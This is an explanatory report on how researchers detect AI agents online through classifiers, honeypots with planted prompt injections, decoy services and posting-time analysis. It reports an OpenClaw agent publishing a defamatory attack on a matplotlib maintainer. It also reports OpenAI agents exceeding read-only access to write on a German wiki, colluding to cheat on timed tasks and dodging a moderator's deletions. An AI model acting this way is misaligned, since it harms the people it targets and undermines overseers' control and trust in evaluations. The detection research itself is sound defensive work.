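Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded behaviour as well and recruited 30 people for comparison. Their test site had seven pages designed to reveal how a visitor perceives and uses a page. Two pages looked identical, but the button worked on only one. Another had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and the last page confirmed a click after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds.

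They ran six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and three traditional crawlers 30 times each. They trained a classifier on 29 runs of each kind and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every run. The table shows how often the classifiers in the two studies were right with each type of evidence.

| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
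|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | Not tested alone |
| Encryption and connection settings | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Request headers | Counted with browser details | 82.0% |
| Browser details | 93.1% | Not used |
| Timing of requests | Not used | 85.7% |
| Behaviour on the page | Not used | 100% |
| All combined | 99.3% | 100% |

The crawlers raised the right-hand column's scores for connection settings, headers and timing because they are very easy to tell apart from browsers. Averaged over only the agents and the people, the F1 score is about 64% for connection settings, 70% for headers and 79% for timing. The two 100% figures already exclude the crawlers, which ran no scripts and so left no record of behaviour.

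Kang and colleagues could hardly distinguish the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents by their connection settings or headers, and the F1 for Google's agent was zero with each. They suggest that the three may share infrastructure, but another possible explanation is that the researchers ran all three in the same kind of browser. Comparing the two studies supports the view that such fingerprints depend on how somebody runs an agent. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier recognised ChatGPT's agent perfectly from its list of encryption methods alone, while Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 46% for OpenAI's agent from connection settings. The order of the encryption methods can also depend on the processor, since Chrome puts a different method first on machines with hardware support for it. A list of fingerprints made in one laboratory may therefore miss the same product on somebody else's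 computer.

All six agents behaved differently enough to be told apart from each other and from the people. AutoGen and Skyvern entered text with almost no key presses, while the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents typed it one character at a time. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the pointer. Skyvern and the three companies' agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, apparently because they planned their route in advance and dropped the final step.

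The skipped page makes the perfect score less impressive. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor opened, and the researchers had asked the participants to complete all seven, so four of the six agents differed from the people in a way unrelated to how they moved or typed. This clue would disappear on an ordinary website, which has no fixed list of pages to complete. Other clues could mislead, because a person whose browser fills in forms automatically also enters text without pressing keys.

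All 30 participants used one of the researchers' laptops. This protected their privacy, but it meant that the "human" connection settings and headers partly reflected that laptop. When Kang and colleagues checked for this effect by removing the features most closely tied to the laptop, the F1 for recognising people from connection settings fell from 97% to 84%, while the combined score stayed at 100%.

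The sample was also too small to show how well the classifier would work on a real site. It raised no false alarms among 30 people, but the 95% interval for the false-positive rate still extends to about 11%. On a site where 1% of visitors are agents, a classifier that caught them all could have a precision from about 8% to 100%. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% would take around 3,800 people with no false alarms.

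Kang and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar agents or newer versions of the ones they had tested, and they expect accuracy to fall as agents change. Fayolle and colleagues noticed differences in several tools within four months. Either group could run a stricter test by training a classifier on data from the people and five of the agents, then checking whether it labels the sixth as an agent or a person. This would be closer to what an outsider needs when looking for an unannounced deployment.

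A site also has to decide whether a visitor is an agent before the visit ends. In Kang and colleagues' test, the combined features reached an F1 of just over 60% after three requests. Most of the early evidence came from the connection and the headers, and behaviour became useful only as the visit went on.

### Recognising the model from clicks and scrolling

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website that already knows a visitor is an agent can also identify the language model controlling it from the model's habits. They were concerned that a site that knows the model could choose an attack that works on it.

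Researchers gave 14 models the same harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on the live Wikipedia and Amazon sites, answering questions or choosing products. A script recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, and the researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, such as the average time between clicks. They left out addresses, headers and connection settings.

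The highest F1 was 96%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of questions. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the models clearly behave differently enough to be told apart. The most useful features concerned timing, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied.

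Recognising an agent's model took a fairly long visit, and a visit of one page and two clicks would reveal very little. The average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for complete sessions.

The habits also depended heavily on what the model was doing and on the software around it. The table shows how the classifier's F1 score changed when the researchers trained it in one setting and tested it in another.

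| Difference between training and test | F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–79% | 7% |
| Other tasks on the same site | 41–56% | 7% |
| Other site | 26–30% | 7% |
| Other harness, with six models | 10–21% | 17% |

With an unfamiliar harness, the classifier did about as well as guessing. When the researchers trained it on both harnesses, its F1 score returned to between 74% and 81%. A site can therefore learn to recognise a model in several set-ups, but it needs labelled examples from each. Two attempts to disguise the agents' behaviour also misled the original classifier, and retraining it on disguised sessions largely restored its accuracy. Retraining takes about three seconds, but labelled sessions are difficult to obtain because a site can collect them only for agents it can run itself.

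Lugoloobi and colleagues included no human visitors in this experiment because they assumed that another method had already identified the visitor as an agent. Their classifier would attribute a person's visit to one of the 14 models, just as Ghaleb's first classifier would have assigned every human pull request to an agent.

However, theirs is the only one of the three studies that tested unfamiliar agents. The researchers left each model out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could recognise that that model's sessions came from an unknown model. The AUC was above 0.60 for most models and highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to recognise when the classifier had trained on it, but when it was left out, its AUC was between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks. On those three sets, the classifier tended to treat it as more familiar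 than the models it had trained on.

These results probably overstate how well the method would detect new agents. The tests paired unfamiliar models with a familiar harness and familiar tasks, but with an unannounced fleet, the harness and tasks could be unfamiliar too.

### A decoy for hacking agents

Controlled studies can't show whether anyone is running agents where nobody expects them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt to find out at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The researchers put servers that looked easy to break into at ten network addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they gave some servers sensitive-sounding names and made sure they appeared in search engines popular with hackers. Visitors could log in over SSH, a standard way to control a remote computer by typing commands.

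The servers tested each visitor in two ways:

1. **Can it follow an instruction in plain English?** The researchers planted messages in the welcome text, in the output of common commands and in some files. The messages asked any language model reading them to run a made-up command, in one case with the name of the first US president added. An ordinary attack script would not understand the request.
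2. **Does it reply faster than a person could?** The researchers' own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person would need several seconds to read the message and type an answer.

Neither test alone was enough to identify an agent, because people can also follow the instructions and most ordinary attack scripts also responded within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov called a visitor that passed the first test a "potential" agent and one that passed both a "confirmed" agent.

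In about three months to January 2025, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, or roughly one per million attempts. The paper gives no total for confirmed agents. It describes one session that passed both tests and another in which the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. The number of confirmed agents is therefore between one and seven.

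The ratio does not measure the share of attackers that were agents, because a single script can make thousands of attempts. If one in a million of the other attempts had passed the first test by mistake, that would have been enough to produce the entire count of eight. Scripts would rarely pass it, but a curious person easily could. The count also leaves out any agent that read the message and ignored it.

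### Does the test still work?

The eight sessions are nearly two years old, and the test is also out of date. In *Say Shibboleth*, published in November, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a similar planted message on five recent models, asking each agent to report its model and harness. In 30 runs, no agent gave its real model name. All the agents recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate them, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, the agent also called the server a decoy or a trap.

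The agents still acted on the message 27 times, sending empty replies, placeholders or a false name that the message had suggested. Planted instructions may therefore still reveal that a visitor is an agent, but no longer which one. However, an agent may tell its operator about the decoy.

The speed test has problems too. The 1.7 seconds came from agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Pasquini and colleagues published the log of an attack by a newer model, Kimi-K3, whose later requests came roughly three to nine seconds apart. A limit near 1.7 seconds would have classed this agent as human, even though most of these requests contained a paragraph of text that no person could have written that quickly. A better test would compare the delay with the amount the visitor had written.

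Agents attacking real servers are also better documented than they were in January 2025. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used these to establish that the attacker had used DeepSeek's model in a harness called Hermes Agent, so it didn't have to infer the model or the harness from behaviour.

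### Making an attacker fill in forms

Pasquini and colleagues wanted a decoy that could identify a visiting agent's model and harness without planting instructions. Their decoys imitate business services that hold something an attacker wants, such as access keys, and release it only after the visitor completes ordinary-looking paperwork.

One decoy prompts visitors to name their model as part of the connection procedure. It then requests a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo a change, which provide a sample of the model's writing style. A classifier breaks this text into runs of two to five characters, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and compares the result with samples from known models.

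Another decoy identifies the harness from behaviour that the model doesn't control. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, and the decoy can detect this from the password the agent later tries to use. The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the visitor's software gives up, and checks whether the software sends several requests at once or one at a time.

The researchers tested the decoys in simulated attacks by 15 models, using three popular harnesses and, for one model, Claude Code. They gave the agents seven kinds of task, from finding weaknesses to copying data.

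| What the researchers inferred | Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 15 | Name given by the agent | 84–90% |
| Model, out of 15 | Writing style | 36–54% |
| Model, out of 15 | Name, or style if there was no valid name | 90–92% |
| Harness, out of four | Reaction to the decoy | 92% |

The ranges cover different decoys and different ways of dividing the data, including tests on a harness or a kind of task that the classifier hadn't seen. The classifier could name the model mostly because agents identified themselves. Using writing style alone was far better than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time, but it was still wrong in roughly half the runs or more.

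When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the share of runs in which the declared name was correct fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy from writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepted any valid name. It recovered to 79% when the researchers made the method ignore the names of models for which it had no writing samples. They tried only three false names, none of which belonged to a model with samples, so this rule may work less well against other false names.

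The 92% for harnesses comes from a simpler task, with four candidates instead of 15, and Claude Code ran with only one model. However, the researchers wrote the rules before the test by studying how about twenty harnesses work, so the result doesn't depend on training on the same attacks and is more convincing than a score from a classifier that has already seen very similar sessions. According to Pasquini and colleagues, an earlier system called Trace named the right model family in 98% of sessions, but its developers had tested one model per family in a single scenario.

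Every attacker in these simulations was an agent, so the percentages measure how well the decoys tell agents apart, not how often they would mistake a person or a script for an agent. The researchers also did not test the style classifier on an unfamiliar model. The classifier always chooses the closest known model, so it would misidentify a new model that gave no valid name.

Pasquini and colleagues have also put decoys on the internet on a small scale. They report real attack attempts, including one that they attribute to DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness. Their tests had included neither the model nor the harness, and the style classifier had no samples from the model, so the attribution must depend on what the visitor said about itself. They describe such findings as sparse and don't say how many there were.

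### True labels or real traffic

Controlled studies and decoys have nearly opposite weaknesses. In a controlled study, researchers send their own agents, so they know what every visitor is and can count the errors exactly. But they also write the agents' instructions, often design the pages, and choose the mix of visitors. For example, people made 3% of the visits in Fayolle and colleagues' data, but they may outnumber agents by hundreds to one on an ordinary shopping site.

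The owner of a decoy on the internet can rarely confirm whether a visitor was an AI agent. Exposed files like those in the Palo Alto Networks case could supply a few true labels if the same attacker had also visited a decoy. Researchers could create more labels by sending known agents to a live decoy that real attackers also visit. The share of known agents detected would measure recall for those agents under realistic conditions.

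False alarms are a smaller problem for a decoy than for an online shop. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to log in to a fake server, so a strict test won't turn away customers. But a hacking decoy attracts only intruders. An agent that buys tickets, reads documentation or edits a wiki has no reason to visit one, so an empty log can't show how many such agents there are. Operators can also build agents to avoid decoys or to look human, which would lower recall in both kinds of study.

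A decoy has one advantage over the laboratory studies and the traffic totals for early warning, because a single well-documented session can show that somebody is running an autonomous hacking agent, even if it is one of eight million attempts.

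## Telling autonomous accounts from human-directed ones by their timing

A commit trailer or a decoy server can show that an agent was active, but not whether a person was directing it. That was the main question about Moltbook, a web forum that opened to AI agents in late January 2026 and where every account supposedly belonged to an agent. Within days, some accounts had founded a religion about crustaceans, discussed their own consciousness and published manifestos against humanity, and outsiders wanted to know whether people had told them to. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the times of the posts to try to find out, in the fullest attempt so far to measure autonomy from public data.

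There were good reasons to doubt that Moltbook's agents were acting autonomously. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. Reporters at 404 Media found that a person could use the exposed system to post as any agent. In RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), the researcher Esteban Ponce de León calls this kind of arrangement a "deniability shield", because people can pass off their own messages as an AI's.

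### Scheduled wake-ups

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals, which Li gives as four hours or more. The agent then reads the forum, decides whether to post or comment, and goes back to waiting. Li reasons that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person telling it to post would make the timing less regular.

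To measure evenness, Li used the coefficient of variation, which compares the spread of the gaps between an account's posts with their average length:

score = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose an account's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the score is about 0.02. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 20 hours, the mean is 5.4 hours, the standard deviation is 8.4 and the score is about 1.6. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean puts accounts that act often and accounts that act rarely on the same scale.

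Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days and scored the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times.

| Score | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These percentages leave out the 82% of accounts that posted too rarely to score. Of all accounts, 2.7% looked autonomous and 9.6% looked human-influenced.

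### Other causes of an uneven rhythm

The method works only if autonomous agents post at regular intervals and human-directed ones don't. Posts at completely random times score about 1, because the standard deviation of random gaps equals their mean. An agent that posts whenever something happens, such as a reply or a news story, can therefore score 1 or more with nobody directing it. Li left comments out of the score for this reason, since accounts that only comment would look irregular "regardless of autonomy", but an agent can also write new posts in reaction to events.

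A heartbeat doesn't guarantee a low score either. If an agent wakes on time but posts at only a fraction p of its wake-ups, chosen at random, its score is √(1 − p), so it scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three quarters of them. The table shows the scores of some invented accounts.

| Account | Score | Li's reading | Who decides what to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent posts at every four-hour wake-up | Near 0 | Autonomous | Agent |
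| Person writes posts in advance and schedules one every four hours | Near 0 | Autonomous | Person |
| Agent wakes every 30 minutes and posts at one wake-up in four | 0.87 | Unclear | Agent |
| Agent responds to events that occur at random | About 1 | Borderline | Agent |
| Agent posts hourly, eight times a day, and its owner's laptop is off the rest of the time | 1.76 | Human-influenced | Agent |

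The accounts that Li calls autonomous also posted too often for a four-hour schedule. Their median was 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Moltbook over 40 days, gives the interval as 30 minutes. An agent on that schedule that posted 11.3 times a day, at randomly chosen wake-ups, would score about 0.87 and fall in the unclear group. Some owners may have set other intervals, but then the low scores don't reflect a four-hour heartbeat.

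An account with few posts can also score low by chance. One that posts five times at random moments has roughly a one in five chance of scoring below 0.5 (about 13% with the sample standard deviation). The more of the 9,838 accounts that were near the five-post minimum, the more of the 15.3% could be due to chance.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same measure and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of their study, counting comments as well as posts, and 99 were irregular. They considered these accounts clearly automated because the median gaps were under four minutes and often under one. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person could post that fast, but the researchers also doubt that an agent was reading and answering posts at that speed. They think it's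 more likely that scripts were submitting in batches.

They also tested whether the accounts posted at random times. Pooling 545,833 gaps between posts from the 100 accounts, they found far more very short gaps than random timing would produce, with 26% under a second. Pooling weakens this test, because a mixture of fast and slow accounts has too many short gaps even if each account posts at random. The sub-second gaps are still hard to explain without automation. Li's score would miss the speed that distinguished these accounts, because it divides by the mean.

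Irregular timing on a scale of seconds is not evidence of a person either. Among the web agents that Kang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's varied most in the time between requests, while Google's was slow but even.

Timing is more convincing when it links accounts to each other. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. This was about a third of all the comments collected up to that date. On the 877 posts where two or more of these accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent owners are unlikely to produce that by chance. One script probably ran all four accounts, although their comments were more varied than usual, which Li says counts against a single operator. Either way, the pattern is evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show whether a language model chose what to write.

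### What the shutdown can validate

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed, so the main check was a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that should affect the two groups differently. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and restarted on 3 February. It had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected the accounts that people were actively directing to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

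The comparison has several problems that make it weaker support than it looks. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that Li reports for the whole sample. Elsewhere, Li reverses the order, explaining a 47.9% autonomous share for 3 to 6 February by saying that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the people did. No agent could have resumed first if the site had reset every login.

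The dates of the outage also conflict. According to the methods section, the site went down on 31 January at 17:35 and returned on 3 February at 13:25, about 68 hours later. According to the introduction, it went down on 1 February, which fits the 44 hours. Either way, the site was offline for all of 2 February, yet Li counts 101 comments by the four busy accounts that day. Li wrote the paper within three weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

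A more serious problem is that the outage itself raises the score. Li's calculation drops gaps shorter than a second but has no step to remove the outage. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full fortnight, except while the site was down, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, for a score of 1.02. With a 68-hour outage, the score would be 1.56. Li's thresholds would put this agent among the human-influenced accounts.

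The same flaw undermines the test. Any account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it has a long gap in its record, so the early returners would tend to look irregular whether or not a human directed them. Accounts that joined later have no such gap, and 37,130 of the accounts first posted after the initial observation period. The shutdown may therefore explain much of the difference between the early returners and everyone else.

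The outage may also help explain why the autonomous share depends so much on the dates chosen. The share was 9.2% for 30 January to 2 February, 39.3% for 7 to 10 February and 15.3% for the full period. Windows of a few days after the restart exclude the outage. They also contain fewer gaps per account, so low scores occur by chance more often.

Even without these faults, the shutdown could only have shown which accounts had attentive owners. An owner who watches an agent closely but never tells it what to write would reconnect it quickly, while one who dictates every post would reconnect late if they were away that week. Attention and direction probably go together to some extent, so a clean result would have been mild evidence for the method.

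The other checks did not support the timing score. Li looked for promotional language, phrases suggesting that an agent had completed an assigned task, and forced references to being an AI. Li also looked at characteristics of the owners' X accounts, such as having no followers. Neither the language nor the account characteristics were associated with timing, with both scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li interprets this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but if timing, language and account characteristics all indicated human involvement, they would probably be at least weakly associated. The results are equally consistent with the timing score not measuring human direction at all.

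Researchers could test the score directly by running a few hundred agents of their own, directing half of them, leaving the other half alone, and measuring how well the score separates the two groups. Such a test would be easy to set up, and Li recommends an experiment of this kind.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li's best-known conclusion is that none of Moltbook's viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous account. For each of six themes, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords. The themes of consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency began with accounts that scored above 1. The account behind the first anti-human post scored 0.88, which is inconclusive. Li couldn't use timing to classify the accounts that started the other two themes, secret languages and the phrase "my human".

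The finding is based on four accounts. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous and the four were chosen at random, the chance that none of them would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or 51%, so the result would not be surprising even if autonomy had nothing to do with which posts went viral. The keywords for consciousness also included "existence" and "awareness", so the earliest match may not be the post that others copied.

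Li adds that the themes became rarer after the restart and attributes this to people no longer promoting them. Li counts anti-human content as human-seeded because it fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions to agents. Themes can also go out of fashion within a week. People may well have staged most of the viral posts, since the site made it so easy, but the timing adds little evidence that they did.

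### Lessons from social-bot detection

Researchers had met similar problems on Twitter. *Social Bots* (2023) describes the development of Botometer, a public tool that used machine learning to score how bot-like an account was. Versions of it had been running for more than seven years. Its developers had an easier task than Li in one respect, because they could train it on accounts already labelled as bots or people.

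It still made large errors. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected scores over three months for 4,134 accounts in English and German, all from sets verified as bots or people. The scores were imprecise, especially in German, and unstable over time, so an account could count as a person in one study and a bot in another without changing its behaviour.

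*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that Botometer misclassified 47% of members of the US Congress as bots. At that false-positive rate, even a tool that caught every bot would flag more people than bots if bots made up less than about a third of all accounts. In May 2019 the rate for Congress suddenly fell to 0.4%. But in January 2021 Botometer still classified the verified accounts of Reuters, the US president and Senator Bernie Sanders as bots, so the improvement on one well-known test group hadn't carried over to all similar accounts.

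Researchers found those errors by testing the tool on people whose identity was certain. Nobody has a comparable list of Moltbook accounts, so the error rates of Li's method are unknown. Operators can also adjust their accounts' timing. *Quantifying Bot Impact* notes that political bots can follow a day-and-night rhythm to resemble real users.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent's timing became evidence in a dispute over a single account. The account, crabby-rathbun, used the name MJ Rathbun and opened a pull request with a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) noted in *12th February 2026* that its profile displayed a row of crustacean emoji of the kind associated with OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change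 to be involved in any new code.

The agent responded with a blog post that accused the maintainer of prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had researched the maintainer's past contributions and personal information, and presented invented details as fact. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the attack to 11 February. The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

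Readers argued over whether a person had ordered the attack, and Shambaugh asked for an analysis of the account's activity times. Robert Lehmann, a reader, sent a spreadsheet showing how to do one. Shambaugh used fuller data and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

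Shambaugh considered this 59-hour run of activity good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is good evidence of automation, since one person could hardly have kept going that long. It is weaker evidence that the agent chose to make the attack on its own, because the operator could have sent it a one-line instruction at any point without interrupting the pattern of activity.

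Shambaugh also plotted the account's activity by time of day, but much of that activity responded to other people, so the plot seemed to reflect when American users were awake more than anything about the agent. Anyone who used such a plot to guess an operator's time zone could be wrong for the same reason.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh had publicly asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, and the timing of its activity hadn't led anyone to the operator. The operator described the agent as a social experiment, running on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and using models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. It was instructed to schedule jobs that checked mentions, found projects and opened pull requests, which would explain the regular activity. The operator claimed to have sent mostly replies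 of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

Shambaugh couldn't verify this. The operator was able to publish on the agent's blog, which supports the claim to have run it, but there was no public log of messages between the operator and the agent. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person had written it or prompted a chatbot by hand. Shambaugh based these estimates only partly on the 59 hours of activity, and also used the speed and style of the writing, the agent's personality file and the operator's own account.

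To support the 5%, Shambaugh cited an estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots. That appears to be Li's finding that 54.8% of accounts with at least five posts had uneven timing. Li's figure is a share of accounts rather than activity, and the accounts it counts are not known to belong to people posing as bots.

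## How outsiders found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In late August 2026, four researchers searched the public internet for signs of AI agents and found about 18,000 posts, most of them on an old German wiki. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had not told the public about them. The researchers found the posts by working out what kinds of website agents might have written on and reading what was there, rather than by relying on a classifier or a timing score.

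Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, investigated the agents' posts with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, along with a searchable copy of the posts.

### Deciding where to look

In July, another group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The four researchers then tried several ways of finding more agents. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, one was to ask Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website an agent could write to if it was only supposed to read. Its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program in its list was the one the German site appears to use.

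This narrowed the search from the whole web to a few kinds of old software, and it led the researchers to DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking programmers. Agents were easy to see there because the wiki had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, whereas on a busy wiki the researchers would have had to pick them out from thousands of human editors. A method that correctly flagged 15,000 agent edits on DseWiki and wrongly flagged all 20 earlier ones would still have a precision of 99.9%.

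The wiki also keeps unusually good public records. It saves every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could reconstruct pages that a moderator had deleted. It publishes the network addresses of all its visitors, even those who only read a page.

A search like this can't show how common such activity is, because the researchers chose sites that agents could write to, not a random sample of the web.

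### Six weeks on the wiki

The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed research task to train or test them. OpenAI meant the agents only to read the web, but they found ways to write to it.

Each task was a series of questions, usually five. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds to answer the first question, then had to wait 43 minutes and 30 seconds for the next. It could prepare during the wait but didn't know what the next question would be. An agent that had already seen the later questions could therefore greatly help one that hadn't. The agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool their results and cheat.

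The table combines the timeline on collusion.wiki with Willison's summary of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edit to DseWiki and start posting lists of useful links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents start writing messages to each other |
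| 19 June | An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and makes a backup page that would be among the last to go |
| 21 June | OpenAI-related network addresses visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The agents stop, having made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days |
| 26 June | Thirty-three OpenAI-related addresses visit |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits, on a different topic |

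The attempts on 11 May happened outside DseWiki. The researchers' timeline lists them on publictestwiki.com, while Willison says they were on the practice page of another wiki.

The agents made about 13,000 edits in the seven days from 16 June, an average of one every 46 seconds, day and night. They made only a few thousand in the rest of the period.

Published figures for the episode's length vary because they start from different events. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives six weeks, which fits the 40 days between the first DseWiki edit and the last edit overall. Counting from the first attempt on 11 May gives 53 days, which is closer to the "roughly two months" in some press reports.

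### Counting the posts

Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters report more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers' report counts 18,000 posts, but that includes other wikis, most of them probably on the same host, prowiki.org. Ars Technica attributes all 18,000 to DseWiki, apparently by mistake. Some accounts give 17,000, possibly because they include a different set of wikis or use a different version of the data.

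All these totals slightly undercount what the agents wrote, because nobody can recover a page that the moderator deleted if its edits were too short for the wiki to save.

The posts carry about 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves, or roughly five posts per name. The number of agents could be well above or below 3,700, because one agent may have used several names and several agents may have shared one.

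### Were the authors agents?

The researchers told Seetharaman and Satter that they recognised the authors as AI agents by their speed, their subject matter and the way they addressed each other. Each clue could be explained in another way, but those explanations are inconsistent with each other.

Speed is good evidence of automation. A group of people could make an edit every 46 seconds, but they would have to work in shifts for a week on a wiki that almost nobody read. Speed doesn't distinguish an agent from an ordinary script, though, since a spam program can post much faster.

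The posts were full of answers to timed technical questions of the kind that AI companies use to train and test their models. They are unlikely to be ordinary spam, which usually advertises something. It is also hard to see why people sharing answers to an online exam would post them under thousands of different names on a dormant wiki.

The posters called themselves and each other agents, and in three posts they used the word "swarm". This is weak evidence by itself, because people can pose as agents, as they could on Moltbook. Their reactions to events are stronger evidence. One noticed the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and warned the others. On 20 June, another posted advice, and 14 minutes later a third reported that it had worked. A fixed script couldn't have reacted this way, and a hoaxer would have had no audience.

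The case for agents was very strong before OpenAI confirmed anything, because people would have struggled to keep up the pace and scripts couldn't have held the conversations.

It was less clear how far the agents were acting autonomously. A person had presumably set the task, and the wiki posts include neither the instructions nor the agents' private reasoning, which only OpenAI has. Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this". That was a reasonable inference, because the agents were cheating on OpenAI's own task, and telling them to share the answers would defeat the purpose of a test.

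### Were they OpenAI's?

About half the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The names were a good lead but not much more, because anyone can choose such a name and agents can give false ones, as they did in the decoy tests by Pasquini and colleagues. Still, a prankster would have had to invent well over a thousand of these names for a wiki with hardly any readers.

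The network addresses were weaker evidence. Much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but anyone can rent a server there, so the Azure addresses did little to rule out other operators. The agents also used addresses from Amazon's and DigitalOcean's cloud services, and from Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is.

The visits from OpenAI were the best evidence. Staff at an American AI company have little reason to read a dormant German programming wiki, yet on 26 June alone it received visits from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI. That day accounted for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at the company.

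These visits may also have been innocent. Somebody might have told OpenAI that agents were using its name, and its staff might have gone to look. The timing makes this less likely, because the agents stopped on 22 June, the day after the first visit, and an outside observer could not have stopped them.

Even so, this is a single coincidence in time. The task might have been due to end that day, or the wiki's moderator might have found a way to block the agents. If OpenAI did shut them down, the edits on 1 and 2 July still need explaining. Their different topic suggests a separate run, but there isn't enough public evidence to confirm that.

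This evidence made OpenAI by far the most likely operator but didn't prove it. Ars Technica describes the researchers' attribution as an educated guess until OpenAI confirmed it. Seetharaman and Satter also had two sources familiar with the matter, but other outsiders couldn't check what those sources said.

### OpenAI's account

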